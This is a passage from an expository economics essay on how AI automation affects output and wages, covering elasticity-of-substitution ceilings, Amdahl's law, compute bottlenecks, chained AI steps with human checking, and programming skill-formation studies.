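These results support the idea that workers shift their effort, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In ordinary regressions without the hiring data, greater concentration raised employment by only 1.3% to 1.9%. The method compares occupations, so it cannot show whether AI changed total employment. Hampole and colleagues also use a CES function for the tasks within a job, so their results do not test whether qualities multiply. Their data end in 2023, before most firms used generative AI.

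More recent US survey data suggest the same. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the arrival of large language models, workers with high AI exposure have increasingly switched activities within their jobs, compared with other workers. Their job-finding and job-changing rates have also fallen more, so switching activities has not fully protected them.

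### Whether the remaining tasks need more expertise

Gans and Goldfarb treat all tasks as alike, but in practice it matters whether machines take over the easy tasks or the hard ones. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) model occupations in which workers must be able to do every task that machines do not, so the hardest remaining task limits who can enter. Automating easy tasks lets workers spend more time on expert work and raises their pay, while automating the expert tasks allows more people to qualify and lowers the wage.

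Their main example is two clerical jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while employment fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost skilled work such as computing prices and kept counting and stocking. Their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and employment rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

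In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained, and rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in required expertise raised wages by 18%. Employment tended to fall where required expertise rose, but it rose in occupations that gained tasks. A count of automated tasks alone would not show this difference.

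Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in accounting jobs, which is that clerks may have become so productive that they could do more work than customers wanted. The model rules this out by assuming a demand elasticity above one.

Evidence from other countries supports Autor and Thompson's prediction about wages better than their prediction about employment. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey that used hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. In that study, automation predicted stagnant wages only when it lowered the required expertise. Such automation also predicted job losses, whereas employment grew in Autor and Thompson's data.

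People in the same occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann simulated automation by language models, using workers' skills estimated from US job histories. In the simulation, office and administrative workers who were best at processing information left those jobs and earned less, while those who were better with customers or at coordinating work stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who moved into these jobs after automation removed the tasks that had kept them out.

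### Redesigned jobs and the last human task

All these calculations take the list of tasks as given, but firms can change it. Gans describes a radiologist who loses image reading to AI but still consults with physicians. The hospital could add oversight of the AI to the radiologist's job or hire a specialist to do it. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, and can widen it when operating the machine requires knowledge of the surrounding work.

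Automation may also reach the last human task. In the ten-task job, a worker with one task left does it ten times as well as at the start, so a machine needs ten times the worker's original quality to match. But replacing this worker also saves the whole wage. If the wage is half the value of output, a machine half as good as the worker breaks even before counting the machine's rent.

For the same reason, Imas expects firms to invest more in automating the last task of a job than in automating one task out of twenty. One reader of Imas's article inferred that workers in O-ring jobs could become increasingly valuable and then lose their jobs abruptly. Pay may change before then, but Gans notes that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the worker's contribution may be worth more while the firm also has a better alternative.

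## Why output stays bounded until the last essential task is automated

A firm needs a worker until machines can do the last task in the job. Across an economy, the tasks still done by humans also limit total output, even if every other task costs nothing. That limit depends on the automated share β, on σ, and on whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

### Fixed proportions and Amdahl's law

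Suppose an economy needs ten tasks in fixed proportions and ten workers do one each. Machines then become infinitely productive at nine of the tasks. If the nine displaced workers stay idle, output does not change, because one person still does the tenth task at the old pace. If all nine switch to the tenth task, ten people do it and output rises tenfold. For any automated share β, output stays the same if the displaced workers remain idle and is multiplied by 1/(1−β) if they move to the remaining tasks.

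When workers move to the remaining tasks, the formula for the gain is Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 paper about parallel processors. According to *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured*, if a fraction f of the work stays as slow as before, the total gain cannot exceed 1/f. If a quarter of the work is left, the gain is at most fourfold. The law assumes that the processor, or the person, spends all the time saved on the rest of the work.

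Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe a small example of this in a South Korean factory that makes electric motors. Machines already did most of the work on the line, but a person still inserted and soldered the power cables, which bend and have to fit into holes with less than a millimetre to spare. One operator spent about 319 seconds per motor on three jobs: 73 running a machine that dips circuit boards, 163 soldering and 84 checking finished motors. A robot now solders while the operator does the other two jobs, which cuts the time to between 160 and 176 seconds per motor and lets this stage process 81% to 99% more motors in the same time. But a complete motor takes 3,197 seconds to make, and Kim and colleagues estimate that the output of the whole process rises by only about 5%.

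Both gains are close to the most that automating this step could achieve. If soldering took no time, the stage would process 104% more motors and the whole factory 5.4% more. The robot comes close to these limits despite being slower than an experienced worker (159 seconds per motor, compared with 141), because its main benefit is freeing the operator's time.

The factory-wide estimate adds up the times of all the steps, which assumes that the factory makes only one motor at a time. If the stages work on different motors simultaneously, the slowest stage limits output. Faster soldering would then raise output a lot if soldering had been the slowest stage, and otherwise not at all.

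### The ceiling when tasks can partly replace each other

The same reasoning works for values of σ between zero and one. Take a large number of equally weighted tasks, with workers spread evenly across them, and choose units so that the amount of each task and total output both equal 1. When a share β of the tasks becomes infinitely productive, their terms in the CES formula fall to zero and only the remaining share, 1−β, counts. If workers stay put, the amount of each remaining task is still 1, and output is

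Y = (1−β)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1−β)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If the displaced workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/(1−β) times as many workers as before. That multiplies output by the same factor:

Y = (1−β)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1−β) = (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives the ceiling on output in both cases, as a multiple of output before automation.

| β | σ = 0, stay | σ = 0, move | σ = 0.3, stay | σ = 0.3, move | σ = 0.5, stay | σ = 0.5, move |
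|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of the economic effects of AI, uses the same two extremes. In one, displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks. In the other, they leave the labour force for good, which gives the same ceiling as if they had stayed in their old tasks, because nobody joins the remaining ones. In reality, some workers will probably move and others won't. At β = 0.9 and σ = 0.3, if half of the displaced workers move, each remaining task has 5.5 times as many workers and the ceiling is about 15. The ceiling would be lower if the newcomers were less capable than the people already there, as a former bookkeeper working as an electrician might be.

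The ceiling depends more on σ as the economy approaches full automation. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the ceiling by 18% at β = 0.5 and by 73% at β = 0.9, and roughly triples it at β = 0.99. An error in σ that has little effect when half of tasks are automated can therefore make long-run projections unreliable.

Automating one of the last tasks also raises the ceiling far more than automating one of the first. If workers move and σ is 0.3, halving the human share of tasks always multiplies the ceiling by 2.7. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore raises the ceiling by the same factor as automating the first half of all tasks. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* likewise concludes that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

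Machines also have to produce more for output to get close to a higher ceiling. Suppose β is 0.9, the displaced workers have moved to the remaining tasks, and machines do 100 times the original amount of each automated task. At σ = 0.3, output is 26, almost at its ceiling of 27. At σ = 0.5, output is 53, about half of its ceiling of 100.

### The ceiling in terms of spending

The share of tasks that machines do is hard to observe, so Jones and Tonetti rewrite the ceiling in terms of cost shares. In the CES formula, a group of tasks with a share s of total cost also accounts for a share s of the sum in brackets. If those tasks become infinitely productive, the sum shrinks to 1−s of its old value, and output is multiplied by

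(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If people do all tasks and are spread evenly across them, s equals β and this formula is the same as the one for workers who don't switch tasks. For a small s, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ), so at σ = 0.5 it is roughly equal to the cost share, s.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for work that a person could do remotely on a computer, so s is one third for cognitive work. The first two rows of the table give the results, and the last two give results with an assumption relaxed.

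| What becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Cognitive work, and labour in the other human tasks doubles | +48% | +100% | +368% |
| Cognitive work, and both that labour and capital double | +138% | +200% | +575% |

(The paper prints 18% where the table has 19%.) These numbers are for the March 2026 draft, which uses σ = 0.3. Bayesian Investor's critique of the paper, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), quotes σ = 0.2, at which infinite cognitive work would add only 11%.

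The formula holds all other inputs fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work contribute nothing elsewhere. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, labour in those tasks would double, and at σ = 0.3 the gain would be 48%. If the economy also doubled its capital, output would more than double. The 19% gain is therefore closer to a short-run effect than to a long-run ceiling.

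The software example is also limited because it covers only tasks that software already does. Cheap programming may matter mostly because it lets software take over work that people do now, and software's current 2% share of GDP does not measure that effect.

### Who earns the scarcity income

As spending on the automated tasks shrinks towards zero, the income goes to whoever supplies the scarce ones. At β = 0.9 and σ = 0.3, if all workers move to the remaining tasks, output and each worker's wage both rise to 27 times their original levels. If the displaced workers leave the labour force instead, output rises to only 2.7 times its original level, but only a tenth of the workers share it, so each of them still earns 27 times the original wage and the other nine tenths earn nothing. Moving between jobs therefore affects how many people receive the higher wage, but not the wage itself.

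This calculation describes the extreme in which machines are so productive that their owners earn almost nothing, and it assumes that labour is the scarce input. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general work by around 2030, after which the weak links would mostly be things like energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add rare earth minerals and space. The income would then go to the owners of power stations, mines and land.

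A low σ makes any scarce input hard to replace, so the elasticity still matters once the weak links are no longer human, contrary to what Bayesian Investor concludes. However, machines can build power stations but cannot increase the number of people, so a limit set by energy could rise much faster than one set by human labor.

### Three long-run endings

Jones and Tonetti distinguish three ways in which automation could end.

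In the first case, machines never learn to do some of the tasks. If these tasks are 5% of the total and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6 at σ = 0.3. If workers also move to the remaining tasks, the factor is 20^(1/(1−σ)), or 72. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do, and capital's share of income falls to zero.

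Both factors start from an economy in which people do everything, but much of the automation has already happened. Jones and Tonetti estimate that by 2023 machines did 81% of tasks in the US private business sector and capital received 42% of its income. If people are equally productive at all tasks and σ is 0.3, making today's machines infinitely productive would add 26% to output. Extending them to 95% of tasks, so that workers concentrate on 5% instead of 19%, would multiply output by another 6.7. Together, these remaining gains would raise output about 8.5-fold, as much as 108 years of growth at 2% a year.

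At the other extreme, wages rise enough to make machines cheaper than workers at every task, and all tasks are automated by some finite date. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and all income goes to capital. Machines build more machines, and the growth rate keeps rising because each generation is more productive than the last.

In the intermediate case, people always do some tasks, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Output is finite at every date, but its ceiling keeps rising. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling grows at the rate x/(1−σ). With σ = 0.3 and x = 2% (roughly the US pace since 1950), the ceiling rises 2.9% a year, even if nobody gets better at any task. Growth accelerates only if x rises. Jones and Tonetti found examples of this case with explosive growth and others in which growth stays finite.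 In their simulations, capital's share of income stays roughly stable.

### How people and machines switch from complements to substitutes

Machines have opposite effects on wages in the first two endings. A numerical version of Growiec's model shows how.

Suppose an economy has one worker, who can do one unit a day of task A or task B, or split the day between them. The tasks have equal weights and σ is 0.5. A machine can do one unit of A a day. Under partial automation it cannot do B, and under full automation it can do a quarter of a unit of B a day.

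| Machines | Output, partial | Wage, partial | Output, full | Wage, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.89 | 1.3 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 23 | 0.89 |

Until there is one full machine, the worker still spends some time on A. More machine time lets the worker shift time from A to B, so it adds exactly as much to output as more human time would. People and machines are perfect substitutes at this stage, and the wage stays at 0.5.

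Once the first machine has taken over A, the worker does only B. Further machines make A abundant and B relatively scarce, so people and machines are now complements and the wage rises. Under partial automation, output and the wage both keep rising toward their limit of 2. With 100 machines, the worker receives 99% of all income.

Under full automation, the wage stops rising once there are two machines. At that point B is so scarce that a machine adds as much output by doing B slowly as by doing A quickly. Additional machines divide their time between the tasks, and people and machines are perfect substitutes again. Output grows without limit while the wage stays at 0.89. With 100 machines, the worker's share of income is 4%.

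The wage is exactly constant only if people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. Growiec shows that if they are slightly imperfect substitutes, wages keep rising but more slowly than output. When people choose their own hours in the model, more machines lead them to work more under partial automation and less under full automation.

Growiec compares Kodak with Instagram. Kodak employed up to 145,300 people while machines did only part of the work in photography. A team of fifteen founded Instagram and sold it two years later for over a billion dollars. The comparison is loose because Kodak's workers also made cameras and film.

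### Whether every task is essential

The ceilings above assume that every task is essential, but many paid activities, such as professional sport, seem unlikely to hold back the rest of the economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, therefore divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. It is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks may include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science, and that supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

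This definition of a bottleneck is broader than the definition of a weak link. In a CES function with σ = 2, a task that people do at a fixed pace does not limit output. But as output grows, one more unit of the task becomes ever more valuable, so the task still counts as a bottleneck. The same is true at every finite σ. A CES function therefore cannot represent supplementary work, and we cannot learn how much of it there is by estimating σ.

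Restrepo assumes that machines can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Machines therefore eventually do all bottleneck work, because if some of it were left to people alone, its value would rise until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to replace them. Supplementary work can stay with people because its value may never rise that far.

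When all work is a bottleneck, output in this economy approaches

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human work, and A is output per unit of compute. Labour and compute are now added together, so a shortage of one no longer limits what the other can produce. Output grows as fast as compute. Workers earn the value of the compute they save, and labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), goes to zero.

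Reaching that limit may require an enormous amount of compute. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers, with perhaps 10^54 possible in the long run. By these estimates, eight billion brains perform at least 80,000 times as many operations per second as all computers.

While only one group of workers can do some bottleneck work, their wage includes the scarcity premium seen in the earlier examples. That premium disappears once machines do the last of their tasks. Wages adjust gradually if a shortage of compute was delaying automation, but drop suddenly if the delay was due to a missing algorithm.

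Restrepo also shows that total wages end up no lower than they were before any of this automation, because workers could always go back to producing on their own in the old way. The argument fails if they would have to compete with machines for land or energy. Thompson and colleagues object that the relevant comparison is with today's partly automated economy, and that workers may well lose from the step to full automation. In the two-task example with 100 machines, full automation leaves the wage above its original 0.5 but at less than half of the 1.96 the worker would earn under partial automation.

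Thompson and colleagues think that unlimited growth requires even less automation than Restrepo assumes. In their example production function, the value of one more unit of a task never exceeds a fixed limit, however scarce the task is. Such an economy can grow without limit by expanding a single task. They conclude that machines only need to do enough tasks to sustain growth. For example, spectators may always want human athletes, but this need not hold back the rest of the economy.

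This matters if people keep some tasks. Jones and Tonetti's list of work that people seem likely to do for decades includes professional sport, rewiring old buildings, teaching kindergarten and looking after patients with dementia. Sport may well be supplementary, but an economy that cannot rewire its buildings has a real bottleneck. Care and teaching are harder to classify, because the answer depends on how much people would give up for more of them as they get richer.

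Two replies to Restrepo argue that output could stay bounded because machines might not take over some essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if there is an essential physical task that machines cannot do at any finite cost, people remain necessary however much compute there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the true bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what machines produce. Both replies reject Restrepo's assumption that compute can replace people at all essential work, but neither disputes his logic.

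The assumption of unlimited compute may also fail. Thompson and colleagues note that improvements in computing power per dollar have slowed, and cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. An essential task can therefore keep limiting output long after a machine becomes able to do it.

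## Sequences of steps and skills learned across tasks

The ceilings calculated so far depend on how many tasks machines do, not on which tasks they do or the order of the tasks. In practice, a firm may leave a task that a machine could do to people because of the tasks around it. Somebody usually has to check a machine's work before anyone relies on it, and a programmer who no longer writes code may become slower at fixing code. Both effects reduce what the first few automated tasks add to output.

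### Chains of steps

Demirer and colleagues model work as a fixed sequence of steps, which correspond to the tasks in earlier models. Every unit of output requires every step, so the steps combine in fixed proportions (σ = 0). The only cost is workers' time, and there are three ways to do a step:

- By hand, it takes a worker time t_M.
- With AI help, the worker spends time t_A prompting the AI and checking the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the worker repeats it until it does, so the expected time is t_A/q.
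- In a chain, the AI does several consecutive steps and the worker checks only the last one. The expected time is the last step's t_A divided by the product of all the q's in the chain.

A data scientist, for example, might choose the question and let AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report. The data scientist would then check only the report and present the findings. The success rates of the AI steps multiply, as in Kremer's model, so adding a step with a success rate (q) of 0.5 doubles the expected time for the whole chain. But nobody has to do that step or check it separately.

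### Giving AI a step that people do better

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three consecutive steps:

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the firm chooses the faster method for each step separately, a person does the first two by hand and uses AI for the third, which takes 35.4 in total. Having the AI do all three in a chain takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The firm therefore has the AI do the second step, although a person could do that step in about half the time.

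Most of the saving comes from the first step, which the AI nearly always gets right. Checking that step separately would take as long as doing it by hand, but in the chain nobody does so. The AI does the second step only because that step lies between the other two. If the firm could move it to the end, a person would do it by hand and the total would fall to 10.7.

The example assumes that checking the last step reveals any mistake in the earlier ones and takes no extra time. That is optimistic, since a well-written report can rest on the wrong data. The three-step chain needs 3.9 attempts on average, so it takes less than 35.4 in total only if each check takes less than 9.1. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains may take longer to check, but argue that adding a step still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than the step would on its own. They also assume that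 every new attempt has the same chance of success, but an AI that misunderstands a step may fail at it every time.

Some programmers already delegate work to AI agents without intending to review the code line by line, but still expect it to do what they wanted. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes this practice among users of Gas Town, a system for running many coding agents at once.

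Handing work from one person to another also takes time, which can be another reason to give AI a step that people do better. In the model, a worker's wage is proportional to all the skill the job requires, and the firm pays that wage even while the worker does the easiest part. Splitting a job between specialists avoids paying for skill they aren't using but adds a hand-off. Demirer and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why professors wipe their own boards, because finding a lower-paid person to do it would take longer than doing it themselves.

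Suppose a job has only the second and third steps, and each requires one unit of skill. Two specialists cost 6 + 4.4 = 10.4, plus the hand-off. One worker who does both steps needs two units of skill and costs 20.9. A chain costs 14.8, because nobody needs the skill for the second step, so it is the cheapest option if the hand-off takes longer than 4.4.

When AI reduces the skill a job requires, combining steps in one job wastes less skill, but the time spent on hand-offs also becomes cheaper. These changes have opposite effects on the breadth of jobs, so the model does not predict whether AI will make them broader or narrower.

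### Clustered and scattered steps

For example, a job might have ten steps that take 10 minutes each. AI can do only five of them. Its success rate on those five is 90%, and each check takes 6 minutes.

If no two of the five AI-capable steps are adjacent, the worker has to check each one separately. Each takes 6/0.9 = 6.7 minutes, and the job takes 83 minutes instead of 100. If all five are adjacent, one chain covers them in 6/0.9^5 = 10.2 minutes, and the job takes 60 minutes. Output per hour rises by 20% in the first case and 66% in the second, although an exposure score would be the same for both.

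If each check took longer, say 9.5 minutes, a single step would take 10.6 minutes with AI and 10 by hand, so a worker with scattered steps would do the whole job by hand. Clustered steps would still form a chain, and the job would take 66 minutes.

MIT Sloan gives the example of teaching and tutoring, which involve similar tasks. Teachers prepare material in advance, so AI can do several steps of the preparation in a row. Tutors go back and forth with a student, so AI has fewer chances to do several steps in a row.

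### Thresholds in AI quality

Better AI can also change which arrangement takes the least labor. Demirer and colleagues consider a step that is hard for AI, followed by one that is easy for it. The hard step takes 6 units of labor by hand, and the easy step takes 8. AI of quality α succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α^11. Checking an attempt at the easy step takes 4 units.

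| AI quality α | Cheapest arrangement | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both steps by hand | 14 |
| 0.5 to 0.92 | AI help with the easy step only | 6 + 4/α, falling from 14 to 10.3 |
| Above 0.92 | Both steps in a chain | 4/α^12, falling from 10.3 to 4 |

Total time starts to fall faster once α passes 0.92, though it does not drop suddenly there. Raising α by 0.01 saves about 0.05 just below that point and about 1.3 just above it. Going from 0.92 to 1 therefore saves more time than going from 0.50 to 0.92. Much of this contrast comes from the exponent of 11, which makes AI unreliable at the hard step until α is close to one. O-ring jobs can also lead firms to automate several tasks at once, but in that case it is because workers' time moves to the remaining tasks.

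### Where people use AI in a workflow

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model with two datasets. One covers 872 US occupations, and the other covers 13,482 steps in 525 business processes, such as procurement.

For the occupations, the researchers took task lists from the US Department of Labor and exposure labels from Eloundou and colleagues. To identify which tasks people use AI for, they used data from Anthropic that match millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to tasks. The task lists have no order, so they used a language model to put each occupation's tasks in sequence. For the business processes, practitioners had recorded the order of the steps, but the researchers had to take the AI labels from the most similar occupational tasks. AI performs 13% of tasks in the first dataset and 4% of steps in the second.

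| Prediction | Occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done by AI come in unbroken runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in randomly shuffled data | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in shuffled data |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the adjacent one | 11 percentage points more likely, or 4 to 6 when comparing similar occupations or similar tasks | Not tested (too few similar steps) |
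| AI does fewer steps where AI-capable steps are scattered | No clear effect (−0.01 to −0.09 standard deviations) | −0.26 to −0.35 standard deviations |

The third row shows how the share of steps done by AI changes when a measure of scattering rises by one standard deviation and the share of AI-capable steps stays the same. The measure is the number of separate pieces of work that would remain if every run of adjacent AI-capable steps became a single chain, divided by the total number of steps.

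The second result is the most informative because it suggests that the order of steps matters. If adjacent steps looked related only because people in some occupations use AI more, steps two places away would look related too, but their effect falls to about zero in the stricter comparisons. Adjacent tasks may still resemble each other in ways that the comparisons miss.

The third result depends on which dataset one trusts. Demirer and colleagues argue that scattering is easier to detect where people recorded the order of the steps. This is reasonable, but the business process data have weaker AI labels and cover less of the economy.

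In the model, the savings come from checking only the last step of a run, but none of the tests shows that workers did this. The labels describe each task separately, and some tasks labelled as automated come directly before manual ones, which the model rules out. The researchers therefore combined the labels for automation and AI help. They describe their results as associations because nothing in the data varied the order of steps or the use of AI independently of other factors. The data also do not measure output, so they cannot show how much more people produce when AI-capable steps are adjacent.

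### Skills that carry over from one task to another

In *Workflows and Automation* (2026), Philip Trammell proposes a different reason why automating part of a job may achieve little. In his account, doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks, and he calls a cluster of such tasks a workflow. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay productive at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because workers then no longer need the practice.

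Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* quotes Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. AI can now write the code, but the programmer still has to debug it. Let r be the programmer's speed at debugging the AI's code, relative to debugging their own. A day's work then takes 0.5/r of a day. At r = 1 the AI saves half the day, at r = 0.75 it saves a third, and at r = 0.5 it saves nothing. If r is below 0.5, the programmer is better off writing the code by hand.

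Trammell also uses this to explain why coding and debugging are usually one job. Two specialists would together need 0.5 + 0.5/r days to do what one person can do in a day.

As evidence, Trammell cites Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

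According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points, not 17.) The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging questions, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Programmers in the other group ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and probably learned more from having to fix them without AI.

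The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.39), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was faster, but many in the other group struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main experiment.

Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked about it until they understood it scored 86%. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may have asked more useful questions.

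The experiment supports Trammell's assumption that writing code helps people learn to debug it, but it does not measure r, because nobody had to debug the AI's code. The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish quickly, so they had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job. People who asked for explanations scored high, which suggests another limit on Trammell's effect. If workers can learn as much by studying the AI's code as by writing their own, AI can take over the writing with little loss of skill.

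*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major programming competitions. Those competitors may use AI to practise more effectively, or they may learn quickly regardless.

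Machines can also learn across tasks. Trammell argues that if they learn from experience and can do a wider range of tasks than any one person, automating two jobs could have more than twice the effect of automating one. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) examines how fast automation proceeds when data from one task help machines with others. When tasks are complements, the automated share rises roughly with the logarithm of time, whether or not data carry over, so it would rise about as much between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10. Stronger spillovers raise the share once but do not change its long-run pace. Both results can hold because Trammell's concerns how much output a given amount of automation adds, while the paper's concerns how long that automation takes.

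### Why early automation adds less than later automation

In both models, as in the plain fixed-proportions case, output is convex in the automated share, so each newly automated step adds more output than the one before. The table compares output per hour in the ten-step job, with the starting level set to 1.

In the plain case, machines do their steps for free and nobody checks their work. The chain column uses adjacent steps, a 90% success rate and 6-minute checks. In the last column, the first five steps are coding and the last five are debugging, and the worker debugs AI-written code at half speed (r = 0.5).

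| Steps AI can do | Plain fixed proportions | One chain with checking | Coding and debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 10 | no limit | 5.8 | no limit |

The plain case follows Amdahl's law, with every automated step saving 10 minutes from a shrinking total. In a chain, the first automated step saves only 3.3 minutes because it requires a check. The second saves 9.3 minutes because the same check covers both steps. Each later step saves slightly less time than the one before because longer chains fail more often, so output keeps accelerating because the total shrinks. Even when AI does all ten steps, output is limited because a person still checks the result. If the AI never failed, the limit would be 16.7.

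In the coding example, automating the first five steps saves no time overall, because debugging takes longer by the same amount of time that the AI saves on those steps. Each debugging step that the AI then takes over saves 20 minutes instead of 10.

Small productivity gains from early automation therefore don't reliably predict how much later automation will add. Marginal Revolution concludes from Trammell's argument that AI will accelerate growth much more slowly than the power of the models suggests, and then perhaps all at once. The length of the delay depends on r and the cost of checking, which neither the Trio experiment nor the workflow data measure.

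The explanations differ in which AI-capable steps people would keep doing. In the plain case, they would keep none, because machines are free. If checking is the obstacle, they would keep isolated steps, and they would hand over more if checking AI's work became faster. If learning is the obstacle, they would keep the steps that teach them most about the rest of the job, even when those steps are adjacent and easy to check.

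## Estimates from consumer spending on goods and services

The ceilings calculated so far use assumed values of σ. Records of consumer spending are among the longest available for estimating it. The limit on tasks also applies to sectors. If every farm and factory were fully automated, goods would be nearly free, but people would still want services such as haircuts, schooling and medical care. How much they gained would depend on how readily they accepted more goods in place of services.

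Past spending gives some evidence. Under the CES formula, the quantity of goods relative to services changes with their relative price to the power −σ. Multiplying by the relative price gives relative spending, which therefore changes with the relative price to the power 1−σ:

s_g/s_s = constant × (p_g/p_s)^(1−σ)

Here s is a share of spending, p is a price, and the subscripts stand for goods and services. Suppose that goods halve in price relative to services:

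| σ | Spending on goods relative to services | Quantity of goods relative to services | Output if goods become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | no change | ×1 |
| 0.3 | −38% | +23% | ×1.1 |
| 0.5 | −29% | +41% | ×1.25 |
| 0.85 | −10% | +80% | ×3.5 |
| 1 | no change | +100% | no limit |

The last column applies the earlier cost-share formula to an economy in which goods are a fifth of output, about their share in the United States according to *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022). If the workers and capital no longer needed to produce goods moved to services, each figure would be a quarter higher.

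### Why workers move to the slowest sector

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, built a growth model around this relationship, with sectors that differ only in how fast their productivity grows. If productivity grows 2 percentage points a year faster in manufacturing than in services, services become 2% more expensive each year relative to manufactured goods. Spending on services relative to goods then grows by (1−σ) × 2% a year, and relative employment grows at the same rate. At σ = 0, employment in services relative to goods doubles in 35 years, while at σ = 0.85 it takes about 230 years.

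As long as σ is below one, workers keep moving between sectors until the one with the slowest productivity growth employs everyone except those who make capital goods. William Baumol described this shift in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease.

Baumol also expected growth to fall towards zero, but left capital out of the analysis. In the model of Ngai and Pissarides, the slowest sector keeps getting more machines. If productivity there never improved, but productivity in making machines grew by 2% a year and capital received a third of income, output per worker in the slowest sector would still grow by 1% a year. This result depends on the Cobb-Douglas function the model uses within each sector, in which extra capital always raises output. In some work extra capital adds little, such as when a barber who already has two pairs of scissors gets eight more.

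### Separating income from prices

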